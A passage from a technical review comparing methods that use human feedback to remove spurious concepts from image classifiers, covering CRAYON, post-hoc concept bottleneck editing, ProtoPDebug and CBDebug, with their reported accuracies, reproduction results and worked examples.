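Zheng and colleagues argue instead that a neuron that is misleading for one class cannot be essential to another in a well-defined task, because some images would then fit both labels. Their method, NeuronTune, therefore zeroes a neuron for all classes if it is misleading for any. After training on the same nine classes, their network scored 37.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 24.9% for ordinary training. This suggests that removing whole neurons can work with nine classes, but their main test of the zeroing step did not include this dataset. Their argument also seems too strong, since a photograph of a dog in a car has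 one correct label in the dataset but contains evidence for two.

A more precise edit would cut a neuron's connection to one class and keep the others. People would then have to judge every pair of neuron and class, which for CRAYON's network and nine classes would mean 18,432 pairs instead of 2,048 neurons. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) used such pairs to find spurious concepts, but took only the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes. Five workers still had to review each of the 1,160 pairs, and they judged 160 to be spurious. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) also asks people about each class separately, but shows them combinations of neurons. Its test set has 75 images for each of 100 pairs of a class and a spurious concept, and every image contains the concept but not the class's object.

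*NeuroInspect* proposes weakening a neuron for every class instead of removing it. Zheng and colleagues tried this on CelebA. Setting the selected neurons to zero gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, but reducing them to a fifth of their strength gave 71.5%, no better than leaving them unchanged (73.0%). Zheng and colleagues retrained the last layer afterwards, which probably allowed it to scale the weakened signals back up.

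### How many answers each method needs

On Waterbirds, CRAYON-Pruning needed 2,060 answers and CRAYON-Attention needed 9,590, two for each of the 4,795 training images. Lee and colleagues also tried both methods with fewer annotations. With votes on only 500 images, about a tenth of the training set, CRAYON-Attention reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.69%. This was slightly better than CRAYON-Pruning achieved with votes on every neuron, and it took about half as many answers. (The paper's text accidentally swaps the 69.69% with the mean accuracy, 83.64%.)

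Pruning worked well only when people had judged most of the neurons. The researchers don't explain why, but the reason is probably redundancy, as in FIND's BiLSTMs, with unjudged neurons still carrying information about the background. Attention guidance changes weights that the network uses for all images, so what the network learns from 500 images can carry over to the rest.

The attention votes can also be reused on another network. Lee and colleagues applied the ResNet50's attention maps and the votes on them to ConvNeXt, a different image network, and raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 66.23% to 76.73%. Votes on neurons can't transfer this way, because neuron 500 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another.

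Xuan and colleagues found that crowd workers needed about 4.5 seconds to judge an attention map on Waterbirds, and that on average 94.6% of them gave the same answer for an image. If judging a patch takes as long as judging a map, CRAYON-Pruning requires about 2.6 hours of human work on this dataset, compared with 12 hours for full attention annotation and 1.25 hours for the version with 500 images.

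The SLIM method needs only 120 answers, which take about nine minutes. It groups images that have similar content and similar attention maps, asks about one typical image in each group, and applies the answer to its neighbours. It then trains on a small selection of images in which the network attended to the right thing against varied backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 89.1%. SLIM cannot handle spurious concepts such as colour or lighting, which have no location in the image. CRAYON's maps and patches probably share this weakness, since workers judge both by where the highlight falls.

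### Whether better votes would help

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested neuron removal on Waterbirds, using a ResNet50 trained on general photographs. With computer-generated outlines that located each bird almost perfectly, they measured how much each neuron depended on the bird or the background. They then trained a new final layer on the 100 neurons most focused on birds, which raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. When they first rotated the activations at random, so that each coordinate mixed many neurons, the best-scoring coordinates gave only 55.8%. Individual neurons therefore separate birds from backgrounds to some extent.

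Directions in the activations separated bird and background information better than individual neurons did. The researchers trained a linear transformation to split the activations into a bird part, a background part and a remainder. A classifier using the 20 main directions of the bird part reached 81.7%, close to the 82.9% of an oracle trained on test images with balanced backgrounds. But learning the split required a background label for every training image, which CRAYON's users would not have. In DINOv2, a newer type of image network, selecting individual neurons did not help at all. More accurate votes would not fix this, because its background information is not concentrated in particular neurons.

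Later projects have mostly tried to replace the voters. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, an AI agent experiments on the final-layer neurons of a dog-breed classifier and selects those that respond to a breed regardless of the background. The researchers then fit a new classifier to these neurons alone, which makes it considerably more robust when the backgrounds change. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, automate votes on image regions. An expert describes each class once in words, and GPT-4o uses the description to judge which highlighted regions are relevant in each image, so the expert's work grows with the number of classes rather than the number of images or neurons.

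## Deleting concepts from a classifier's final layer: post-hoc concept bottlenecks

FIND and CRAYON start with neurons, so people have to work out what each one responds to. Yuksekgonul and colleagues start with a list of named concepts instead. They find a direction in the network for each name, then replace the network's final layer with one that can use only these concepts. A person correcting the classifier sees names such as "dog" or "wood" and deletes the ones that shouldn't affect the answer.

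The result is a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), called "post-hoc" because the concepts are added after the network is trained. An ordinary concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for its training images, which meant 112 labels per image in a comparison on bird photographs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* had already considered reading concepts out of a trained network, but found two drawbacks. The scores were less accurate than those of a built-in bottleneck (an average correlation with the true values of 0.72, against 0.84), and it was unclear how to change one concept in the network without affecting others. A PCBM avoids the second drawback because it predicts from weighted sums of the concept scores, whose weights anyone can change.

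### From an embedding to a list of weights

An image network without its final layer turns each photograph into a vector *h*, called an embedding. To add a concept such as "striped", the researchers take 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and compute a concept activation vector *c* from their embeddings. These images can come from a different dataset than the training images. For everyday photographs, the researchers used 170 concepts from the Broden collection, which includes objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness.

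The score of concept *i* for a photograph is the length of its embedding along *c*ᵢ, measured in units of *c*ᵢ:

*s*ᵢ = (*h*·*c*ᵢ) / (*c*ᵢ·*c*ᵢ)

For the waterbird with *h* = (4, 2, 1) and the water direction (1, 1, 0), the score is 6/2 = 3. The formula scores each concept separately. If the vectors for "dog" and "fur" point in similar directions, a photograph of a dog will score high on both, and deleting "dog" will leave much of the same information in the "fur" score.

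The second way to get concept vectors needs no example images. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has one network for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. The vector for "stripes" is the text network's output for that word. The researchers took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of relations such as "a cat has whiskers". The method works only for classifiers built on CLIP or a similar model. CLIP also represents specialist terms poorly, such as "blue-whitish veil", which dermatologists look for when they diagnose melanoma.

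Finally, the researchers train a new linear layer that computes a score for each class from the concept scores, while the rest of the network stays frozen. The training loss includes a penalty on the weights:

penalty = λ/(*NK*) × (0.99 × sum of |*w*| + 0.01 × sum of *w*²)

Here *N* is the number of concepts, *K* is the number of classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a person has fewer concepts to read for each class.

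The loss in accuracy from adding the bottleneck depends on the concepts. On a skin-lesion dataset, a bottleneck with just eight medical concepts reached an accuracy of 0.887, compared with 0.891 for the original network. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy fell from 0.701 to 0.432 with the Broden concepts and to 0.560 with 527 concepts from CLIP.

For such cases there is a hybrid version, PCBM-h. It adds a residual predictor *r*, a second linear layer that uses the whole embedding:

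class scores = *g*(*s*) + *r*(*h*)

where *g* is the layer that uses the concept scores. The researchers train *r* after freezing *g*, so it learns to correct the errors that the concepts leave. With the Broden concepts, it raised accuracy on CIFAR100 from 0.432 to 0.684.

### Pruning and rescaling

The user prunes a concept from a class by setting the concept's weight for that class to zero. Suppose the class "table" has three positive weights: 0.3 for "wood", 0.2 for "drawer" and 0.5 for "dog", the last because every table in the training photographs had a dog next to it. A new photograph of a table without a dog scores 1 for wood, 1 for drawer and −0.4 for dog.

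| | Dog weight | Wood weight | Drawer weight | Score for "table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pruned | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pruned and rescaled | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the class "stove" scores 0.7 on the same photograph, pruning alone is not enough to change the answer to "table". Rescaling makes up for the lost weight by multiplying each remaining weight by

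1 + (sum of pruned weights) / (sum of remaining weights)

which is 1 + 0.5/0.5 = 2 in this case. The weights then add up to 1.0, as they did before the edit. (The sums use absolute values, but the experiments pruned only positive weights.)

Pruning raised the score for "table" here only because the dog score was negative. If the dog score had been positive, pruning would have lowered the score for "table". Rescaling doubles the evidence from wood in every photograph, including those of other wooden things, so the classifier may predict "table" too often.

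The edit affects only one class, so a user can delete the concept "dog" from the class "table" and keep it for a class where dogs are relevant. FIND and CRAYON remove a neuron for all classes at once, and judging each neuron separately for each class would require far more answers. A PCBM has fewer concepts to judge than a network has neurons, and it can list the most important concepts for any class by name.

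These edits involve no fine-tuning, whereas FIND, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it, prunes neurons chosen by users and then fine-tunes the model. They claim that their own edits, unlike most earlier ones, require no data from either the training or the test domain, which helps when the training data are private or lost. Without fine-tuning, there is no further training that could restore the deleted concept, but the final layer also can't learn to use better evidence in its place.

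### Ten shifts with a known spurious concept

The researchers first tested editing on cases where they knew which concept was spurious. They used MetaShift, a dataset by Liang and Zou that groups photographs of an object by what else is in the picture. In one test, all the training photographs of tables contained a dog, and the test photographs of tables contained a cat instead. Each classifier had five classes, only one of which shifted like this. Unlike in Waterbirds, the training data contained no exceptions for the shifted class.

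For each of ten such shifts, the researchers pruned the spurious concept from the shifted class. As an oracle comparison, they fine-tuned the final layer on images from the test domain. A user who had such images would have little need to edit by hand.

| Average accuracy | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
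| PCBM-h | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Pruning with rescaling improved accuracy almost half as much as fine-tuning did. It raised accuracy in eight of the ten shifts and lowered it in none. Pruning alone helped much less, raising accuracy in five shifts, lowering it in three and making no difference in two. Its largest gain, from 0.62 to 0.76, was for cars photographed with cats in training and with dogs in testing. The ten results for pruning alone average 0.677, slightly below the reported 0.686.

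These figures seem to cover only the shifted class, because each individual result corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 50 images or fewer. This makes the benefit of rescaling hard to judge. Larger weights for "table" make the classifier more likely to answer "table", which can raise accuracy on tables without making the classifier better at recognising them. Accuracy on the other four classes would show whether this happened, but the researchers report it only for their second experiment.

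### Thirty users and nine scenarios

In the second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove. They were machine learning practitioners and researchers who didn't know what was wrong with the training data. Each worked through nine MetaShift scenarios, with classifiers that used CLIP concepts. For each scenario, they saw the names of the five classes, the class to correct, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. Their instructions were to remove concepts that might make the classifier less accurate in the real world, such as those that seemed unrelated to the class. They didn't see any accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios.

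On average, users pruned 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34.3 seconds, or about five minutes for the whole set. The researchers compared the users' choices with random pruning from the same ten concepts, and with a greedy oracle that repeatedly removed whichever concept helped most on images from the test domain. Both methods removed as many concepts as the user had. The table gives accuracy on the shifted class, and the brackets show the concept that accompanied that class in training.

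| | Unedited | Random pruning | Users | Greedy oracle | Fine-tuned oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed (dog) | 0.720 | 0.647 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.900 |
| Keyboard (cat) | 0.520 | 0.412 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.980 |
| Bed (cat) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.813 | 0.804 | 0.820 |
| Couch (cat) | 0.680 | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Painting (lamp) | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.607 | 0.635 | 0.520 |
| Pillow (clock) | 0.740 | 0.760 | 0.811 | 0.799 | 0.720 |
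| Television (fireplace) | 0.420 | 0.428 | 0.459 | 0.483 | 0.880 |
| Fork (tomato) | 0.600 | 0.581 | 0.642 | 0.685 | 0.960 |
| Car (snow) | 0.620 | 0.651 | 0.777 | 0.737 | 0.720 |
| Average | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |

Each of the 30 users improved average accuracy over the nine scenarios, and eight improved accuracy in every scenario. Random pruning slightly reduced average accuracy, so the users' gain came from choosing the right concepts. FIND's debugging experiments and CRAYON did not include a random pruning control.

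The users' edits also did little harm to the other classes. Averaged over the nine scenarios, overall accuracy on the five classes rose from 0.803 to 0.822. A ten-point gain in one of five classes would alone raise overall accuracy by two points, so accuracy on the other four must have stayed about the same.

The gains varied widely between scenarios. Keyboards gained almost 27 points and paintings less than three. For televisions, even the greedy oracle reached only 0.483, so better choices from the list would hardly have helped. Fine-tuning reached 0.880, so the information needed to recognise these televisions was probably in concepts outside the top ten or in weights that were too small. Better choices would have helped with couches, where the greedy oracle did 13 points better than the users.

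Users did better than the greedy oracle on three scenarios, including cars, and fine-tuning made the classifier worse on paintings and pillows, so neither oracle is an upper limit. Both oracles used a sample of images from the test domain, and the researchers measured accuracy on other images from that domain.

The study made the task easier than most real corrections would be. Users chose from ten names instead of interpreting hundreds of neurons. They were also told which class had the problem, although finding that out can be a large part of the work. The spurious concepts were mostly ordinary objects with no obvious connection to the class, such as a cat on a keyboard, whereas someone correcting a skin-lesion classifier would need medical knowledge to make the same kind of decision. The volunteers' experience with machine learning may also have helped, since they would know that classifiers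 pick up on such coincidences, but the study had no non-experts for comparison.

Even so, these users did better than the practitioners in Wu, Weld and Heer's study of sentiment classifiers. A list of a class's ten strongest concepts partly provides the overview that Wu, Weld and Heer recommended, but the two tasks differ too much to tell whether the list explains the better results.

### What the residual predictor can keep

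In the hybrid model, deleting a concept from the bottleneck doesn't delete it from the residual predictor. Suppose the bottleneck gives "dog" a weight of 0.5 for the class "table", and the residual predictor has learned to add another 0.2 along the same direction. Pruning "dog" only reduces the total from 0.7 to 0.2. The user can't see the remaining 0.2, because the residual predictor works on the embedding, which has no named parts. Training also encourages the residual predictor to rely on dogs if every table in the data appears with one, because detecting the dog then corrects the bottleneck's mistakes on tables as well as detecting the table does.

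Yuksekgonul and colleagues say this is why editing helped PCBM-h less in the ten controlled shifts, where pruning and rescaling gained 0.058 on average for PCBM-h and 0.093 for the plain PCBM. In the user study, however, the gains were almost equal (0.094 and 0.099). The residual predictors there may have relied less on the spurious concepts, but the researchers didn't measure this.

On the two CIFAR datasets, they found that the residual predictor mostly changed the bottleneck's answer when the bottleneck's confidence was low and its answer was likely to be wrong. But the test images resembled the training images, so a residual predictor that relied on a spurious concept would have looked just as helpful. A user can switch the residual predictor off, which guarantees that only the listed concepts affect the answer but loses the accuracy it added. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning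 with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which the residual preserves the original performance but makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck.

### Attempts to repeat the editing results

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues tried to reproduce the study. They largely confirmed that a PCBM can match the original network's performance and that it doesn't need a labelled concept dataset, but they could not confirm that editing improves the PCBM. On MetaShift, accuracy was 0.8637 before editing, 0.8639 after pruning and 0.8638 after pruning and rescaling.

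The reproduction's code runs six shifts on a CLIP network, while the original test used ten shifts and a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original paper calls its network a ResNet50 in one place and a smaller ResNet18 in another, and Midavaine and colleagues mention that details and code were missing. The reproduction's unedited models were much more accurate than the original ones, which scored 0.656, perhaps because Midavaine and colleagues measured accuracy on all five classes, or because their models relied less on the spurious concepts and so had less to correct.

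Their repeat of the user study is harder to explain away. Accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.733 after the users' pruning, to 0.741 after random pruning and to 0.747 after greedy pruning. The starting value is close to the original models' 0.803 on all five classes, so Midavaine and colleagues may have measured accuracy on all five classes too. But on that measure, users' pruning in the original study raised accuracy by two points instead of lowering it by nine. The greedy oracle's choices reduced accuracy almost as much as the users' did, so the users' judgement can't be the main problem. Removing that many concepts seems to have harmed these models whichever ones were removed.

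*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a similar result. In a test on six MetaShift shifts, pruning without retraining reduced a linear bottleneck's accuracy from about 0.850 to 0.781. When the researchers deleted "cat" from a classifier that had learned beds from photographs with cats, its accuracy on beds fell to zero.

The penalty on the weights might explain such a collapse. If a cat appears in every training photograph of a bed, "cat" may be enough to identify the class, and the penalty then discourages weights on "pillow" or "blanket". Deleting "cat" leaves little or no evidence for the class, and rescaling can't help if no weights remain. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, therefore argue for retraining after removal.

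Yuksekgonul recommends the reproduction study on the original project's code page. The positive results for editing come from one research group, and the two later tests found either no benefit or a loss. How well a concept can be removed from a PCBM probably depends on what else the final layer learned to use, which varies with the network, the concept list and the strength of the penalty.

### Whether a concept score measures what its name says

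A user who deletes "dog" assumes that the "dog" score measures dogs. A classifier can be accurate even if its scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by replacing the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR100, classifiers with random vectors were about as accurate as classifiers with the same number of named concepts. Random vectors have no meaning, but together they preserve much of the information in the embedding, and the final layer learns to use it.

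The researchers also tested concept vectors learned from images unlike those in the task. They used artificial pictures of shapes with different colours and textures, for which the correct concepts are known. Vectors learned from abstract patterns identified the concepts in 98% of cases on similar patterns but in only 77% on the task's pictures. The final layer still classified every picture correctly because it had adapted to the faulty scores. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed rule that would classify every picture correctly if the scores were right, accuracy fell to 21%.

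They didn't edit any of these models, but the result matters for editing because the concept vectors in the controlled MetaShift test came from Broden, whose pictures differ from MetaShift's. If the "dog" vector partly measures something else in the new pictures, deleting it also removes that other information and may leave some of the dog information behind.

Vectors from CLIP can also have misleading names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list the five strongest concepts for several everyday objects, and those for "cup" include "coaster brake", a type of bicycle brake. CLIP probably links the phrase to drinks coasters. A user who saw only the name could reasonably delete the concept as irrelevant to cups, without knowing that this would remove evidence about what cups stand on.

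## Removing concepts and then retraining: ProtoPDebug and CBDebug

Retraining after a deletion lets the classifier learn to use better evidence, but if the training images are unchanged, it may just learn another way to detect the background. Several methods address this by penalising the classifier for using what the user rejected, or by changing the training data so that the rejected concept no longer predicts the label.

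### A penalty on symbolic explanations

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) applied such a penalty to a model with two parts. The first part turns a picture of simple objects into a table, with one row per object and entries for its size, shape, colour, material and position. The second part predicts the class from the table. The researchers estimated how much each entry contributed to a prediction by tracking how the output changes as the entries increase from zero to their actual values. A user can then object to the model's use of "grey". Highlighting a region of the picture wouldn't allow this, because a highlighted grey cube doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered.

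Their main test used CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Every picture in the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test. In the second class, the material of a sphere is similarly fixed in training but not in the test. The third class has no spurious concept.

The training loss is

loss = classification loss + λ × average over images of the sum of (*A* − *e*)²

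where *e* is an entry's contribution to the prediction, *A* is 1 if the user says that the entry should matter and 0 if not, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Test accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. When the researchers corrected an ordinary image network with exact outlines of the relevant objects, its accuracy only went from 70.3% to 70.8%. However, a simulated user supplied the full, correct class rule for every training image. Someone who knew these rules could apply them to the table directly and wouldn't need to train the second part at all.

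The researchers also tried a more realistic kind of feedback, a single rule that grey should never matter. The penalty is the squared gradient of the log outputs with respect to the "grey" entries, so it grows the more a small change in greyness would affect the predictions. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to 83.5% on the first class, but only from 81.7% to 83.3% over all three. Since the classes count equally, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Stammer and colleagues don't discuss this loss. The results varied a lot between runs, by 8.4 points for the first class and 6.5 overall.

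### ProtoPDebug: forbidding image patches

The tables in that model need a fixed list of attributes. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, developed a method called ProtoPDebug for networks that find their own concepts. A part-prototype network learns a few prototypes for each class, each of which is the activation vector of a small patch from a training image. It compares each prototype *p* with every patch *q* of a new picture, using the formula

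act(*p*, *q*) = log(‖*p* − *q*‖² + 1) − log(‖*p* − *q*‖² + ε)

where ‖*p* − *q*‖ is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a tiny number. With ε = 0.0001, the activation is 9.2 for identical vectors and 0.7 for vectors at a distance of 1. The network keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up these activations, with weights, to score each class. People can look at the patches, so a prototype that shows a branch instead of a bird is easy to spot.

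Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) explain in a later version of the paper that simply deleting that prototype doesn't work well. If the other prototypes can still change during fine-tuning, one of them may learn the branch again. If they can't, the network may have few useful prototypes left, because it relied mainly on the branch and never learned good ones for the bird.

ProtoPDebug therefore keeps all the prototypes and changes what they can learn. For each prototype, the user looks at the training images that activate it most. If the user rejects a match, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all of them. The user can also approve good patches. Fine-tuning then adds two terms to the usual loss:

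forgetting loss = average over classes of the largest act(*p*, *f*)

remembering loss = −(average over classes of the smallest act(*p*, *v*))

Here *p* runs over the prototypes of a class, *f* over its forbidden patches and *v* over its approved ones. The forgetting loss is high if any prototype resembles any forbidden patch. The remembering loss pushes prototypes towards the approved patches, so that the network keeps good concepts while it unlearns bad ones. After retraining, the user inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until the user has none left to reject. Unlike FIND's mask, the forgetting loss is only a penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that the network stops using a forbidden patch.

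In the first test, the researchers pasted coloured squares onto the training images of three out of five bird species. With one forbidden patch per square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on images without them. IAIA-BL, an earlier method in which people mark irrelevant pixels in individual images, did worse, even with every training image marked. A forbidden patch applies to every image in which the square appears, whereas a pixel marking applies only to the image it was made on. But the squares all looked alike, which made them much easier to forbid than a natural background.

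The second test used natural backgrounds and five species for which the original network relied heavily on the background. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. More than half of the gain in F1 came from one species, and the score for another fell slightly. New spurious concepts appeared after the first corrections. For one species, the network stopped using tree branches and started using a chain, which the user then had to reject too.

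On chest X-rays, four rounds of corrections raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. The improvement is large, but the classifier is still poor. If the score refers to the COVID class alone, labelling every test X-ray as positive would give 0.51. The researchers also reduced the weights of two other loss terms from round to round, which may have contributed to the improvement.

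People giving feedback don't seem to need special training, at least for images of birds. In an online experiment by Bontempelli and colleagues, laypeople found the task simple, and their answers helped the network learn prototypes without spurious concepts.

### CBDebug: turning rejected concepts into weights

CBDebug, short for Concept Bottleneck Debugger, changes the training data instead of adding a penalty. Enouen and Galhotra use the scores that a concept bottleneck has already given every training image for every concept. If a user rejects "lake" and "forest", the scores for those concepts show roughly which birds are on water and which are on land. The user's few answers therefore provide approximate background labels for all 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' method requires people to supply the background labels.

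The next step is permutation weighting, which gives each image a weight that makes the rejected concepts less useful for predicting the label. CBDebug makes a copy of the training data and shuffles the labels, so that the concept scores in the copy have nothing to do with the labels. Then it trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of scores and label from shuffled ones. If η is the probability that this classifier gives for a pair being shuffled, the weight of the image is

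*u* = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on water is common in the real data and rarer in the shuffled data, so η is low. If η is 0.375, the weight is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. A waterbird on land is rare in the real data but would be common if labels and backgrounds were unrelated, so η is high. If η is 0.877, the weight is 0.877/0.123 = 7.1. These are the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for the two groups. During retraining, misclassifying a waterbird on land therefore counts about 12 times as much as misclassifying one on water.

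With exact background labels, the weights would be more extreme. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 1,113 show waterbirds and 1,241 have a water background. Shuffling would therefore put about 1,113 × 1,241 / 4,795 = 288 waterbirds on water, compared with 1,057 in the real data, so the correct weight for this group is 288/1,057 = 0.27. The same calculation gives 14.7 for waterbirds on land.

| | Training images | Weight with exact background labels | Average weight in CBDebug |
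|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

Exact weights would give land backgrounds 74% of the total weight in both classes, so the background would no longer help to tell the classes apart. CBDebug's weights give land backgrounds about 39% of the total for waterbirds, up from 5% without weights, but 88% for landbirds, so the background still predicts the label, though less reliably. The imbalance probably remains because the concept scores are imperfect background labels and cover only the concepts the user rejected.

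The last step before retraining adds rejected concepts to images that fit the bias. The lower an image's weight, the more likely CBDebug is to alter it. To get the probability, CBDebug subtracts the weight from the largest weight in the dataset, scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and usually squares it. For example, if the weights ran from 0 to 10, an image with a weight of 0.6 would have a probability of 0.94², or 88%, and one with a weight of 7.1 would have a probability of 0.29², or 8%. For a post-hoc bottleneck, CBDebug blends each chosen image with a generated picture of a randomly selected rejected concept, using 75% of the original and 25% of the generated picture. A photo of a waterbird on a lake might get a faint layer of bamboo but keep its label. For a part-prototype network, CBDebug pastes in patches that show the rejected concepts.

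### Six users and two types of model

Six computer science graduate students tested the method on a post-hoc concept bottleneck with a CLIP network and on PIP-Net, a newer part-prototype network. Each student corrected both models on Waterbirds and on a MetaShift task of telling cats from dogs, where indoor and outdoor settings were spurious concepts. For the bottleneck, the students saw a list of concept names, and for PIP-Net they saw the ten patches that activated each concept most. The instructions explained spurious concepts using the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow.

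The researchers trained three copies of each model for each task, and two students corrected each copy, for a total of six sessions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The standard deviation is over the three copies for the original models and over the six sessions for the rest.

| | Bottleneck, Waterbirds | Bottleneck, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
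| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Removal only | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| ProtoPDebug | – | – | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 |
| Weighting only | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| Altered images only | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 |
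| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

CBDebug had a higher average than the original model and ordinary retraining in all four cases. The largest gain was 26 points, for the bottleneck on Waterbirds, but those results varied by 16 points between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra warn that post-hoc bottlenecks are very sensitive to random choices made in training. Even after correction, the bottleneck was far less accurate in its worst group than the uncorrected PIP-Net.

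It is less clear that CBDebug needs both of its steps. On Waterbirds, weighting alone did slightly better than the full method for the bottleneck model, and altering images alone did not improve it. For PIP-Net, the full method beat either step alone by about four to five points. On MetaShift, most of the differences between the three versions were no larger than the variation between sessions.

ProtoPDebug made no difference to PIP-Net, which is surprising after the results on the five bird species. One possible reason is that these students gave feedback only once, whereas users normally inspect the network after each round and reject any new spurious concepts. Another is that ProtoPDebug was originally tested on a network with two prototypes per class, but PIP-Net uses about 100 to 200 concepts, so it has many more ways to represent a background that differs slightly from the forbidden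 patches.

Enouen and Galhotra also ran Learning from Failure, which uses the course of training instead of human feedback to guess which images go against the bias. Comparing it with CBDebug gives some idea of how much the human feedback adds. Learning from Failure raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy to 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. Accuracy with CBDebug was four points higher on Waterbirds but only about one point higher on MetaShift. The researchers did not test CBDebug with randomly chosen concepts, which would have shown directly whether the students' choices mattered.

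### How ordinary retraining brings the background back

For PIP-Net, ordinary retraining undid most of the improvement from removal. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4% after removal, then fell to 72.5% after retraining. These differences are small compared with the variation, but the same problem is clearer in the bottleneck models' concept lists.

In one bottleneck, the five strongest concepts for "waterbird" included "harbor" and "lake" before the correction, and "water" after removal and ordinary retraining. For "landbird", they included "forest" and "tree" before and "bamboo" after. In the MetaShift task, the strongest concepts for cats included "bookcase" before the correction and "bedroom" after it, both of which suggest that the picture was taken indoors.

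This can happen because the students judged only the concepts that the model was using. The full list for Waterbirds has hundreds of concepts, but the penalty on the weights leaves only about 10 to 30 with any influence. When "lake" is removed, "water" is still on the list and predicts the label almost as well. A user could reject "water" too and retrain, as in ProtoPDebug's rounds, but the list also has "river", "sea" and "sand".

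After CBDebug, the top five concepts for both classes named only parts or colours of birds, such as "hooked seabird beak" and "blue upper tail". This is encouraging, but the names don't prove that the model stopped using the background. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that a concept score can measure something other than what its name describes. "Orange nape" and "orange eyes", both on the new list for waterbirds, also seem odd choices for gulls and pelicans. Worst-group accuracy averaged 52%, so these models probably still got information about the background.

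### Why removal helped in one study and hurt in another

Removing concepts without retraining lowered the bottleneck's worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 73.9% on MetaShift, but it raised accuracy by ten points in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' user study. The two studies used the same type of model but differed in several ways that could each explain part of the conflict.

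A small example shows how removal can do harm even when the user picks the right concept. Suppose a bottleneck calculates

score = 3 × water + 1 × beak − 2

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. Water and beak are each 1 if present and 0 if not, and only waterbirds have the beak in question.

| | Original | Water removed | Water removed and weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | −1 (wrong) | 2 |
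| Waterbird on land | −1 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | 2 |
| Landbird on water | 1 (wrong) | −2 | −2 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | −2 | −2 |

After removal, the background has no effect, but the model never answers "waterbird". Its constant of −2 was right for a model that could add 3 for water. Retraining could fix this by changing the constant. So could the rescaling that Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed, which multiplies the beak's weight by 1 + 3/1 = 4. In their controlled tests, rescaling accounted for about two thirds of the gain from editing. Enouen and Galhotra only set the weights to zero.

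The example also shows why the choice of accuracy measure matters. Accuracy on landbirds alone would rise from 50% to 100%, while worst-group accuracy would stay at zero. The 2022 study mainly reported accuracy on the one class that users had edited, which can hide damage elsewhere. But that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy over all five classes also rose slightly.

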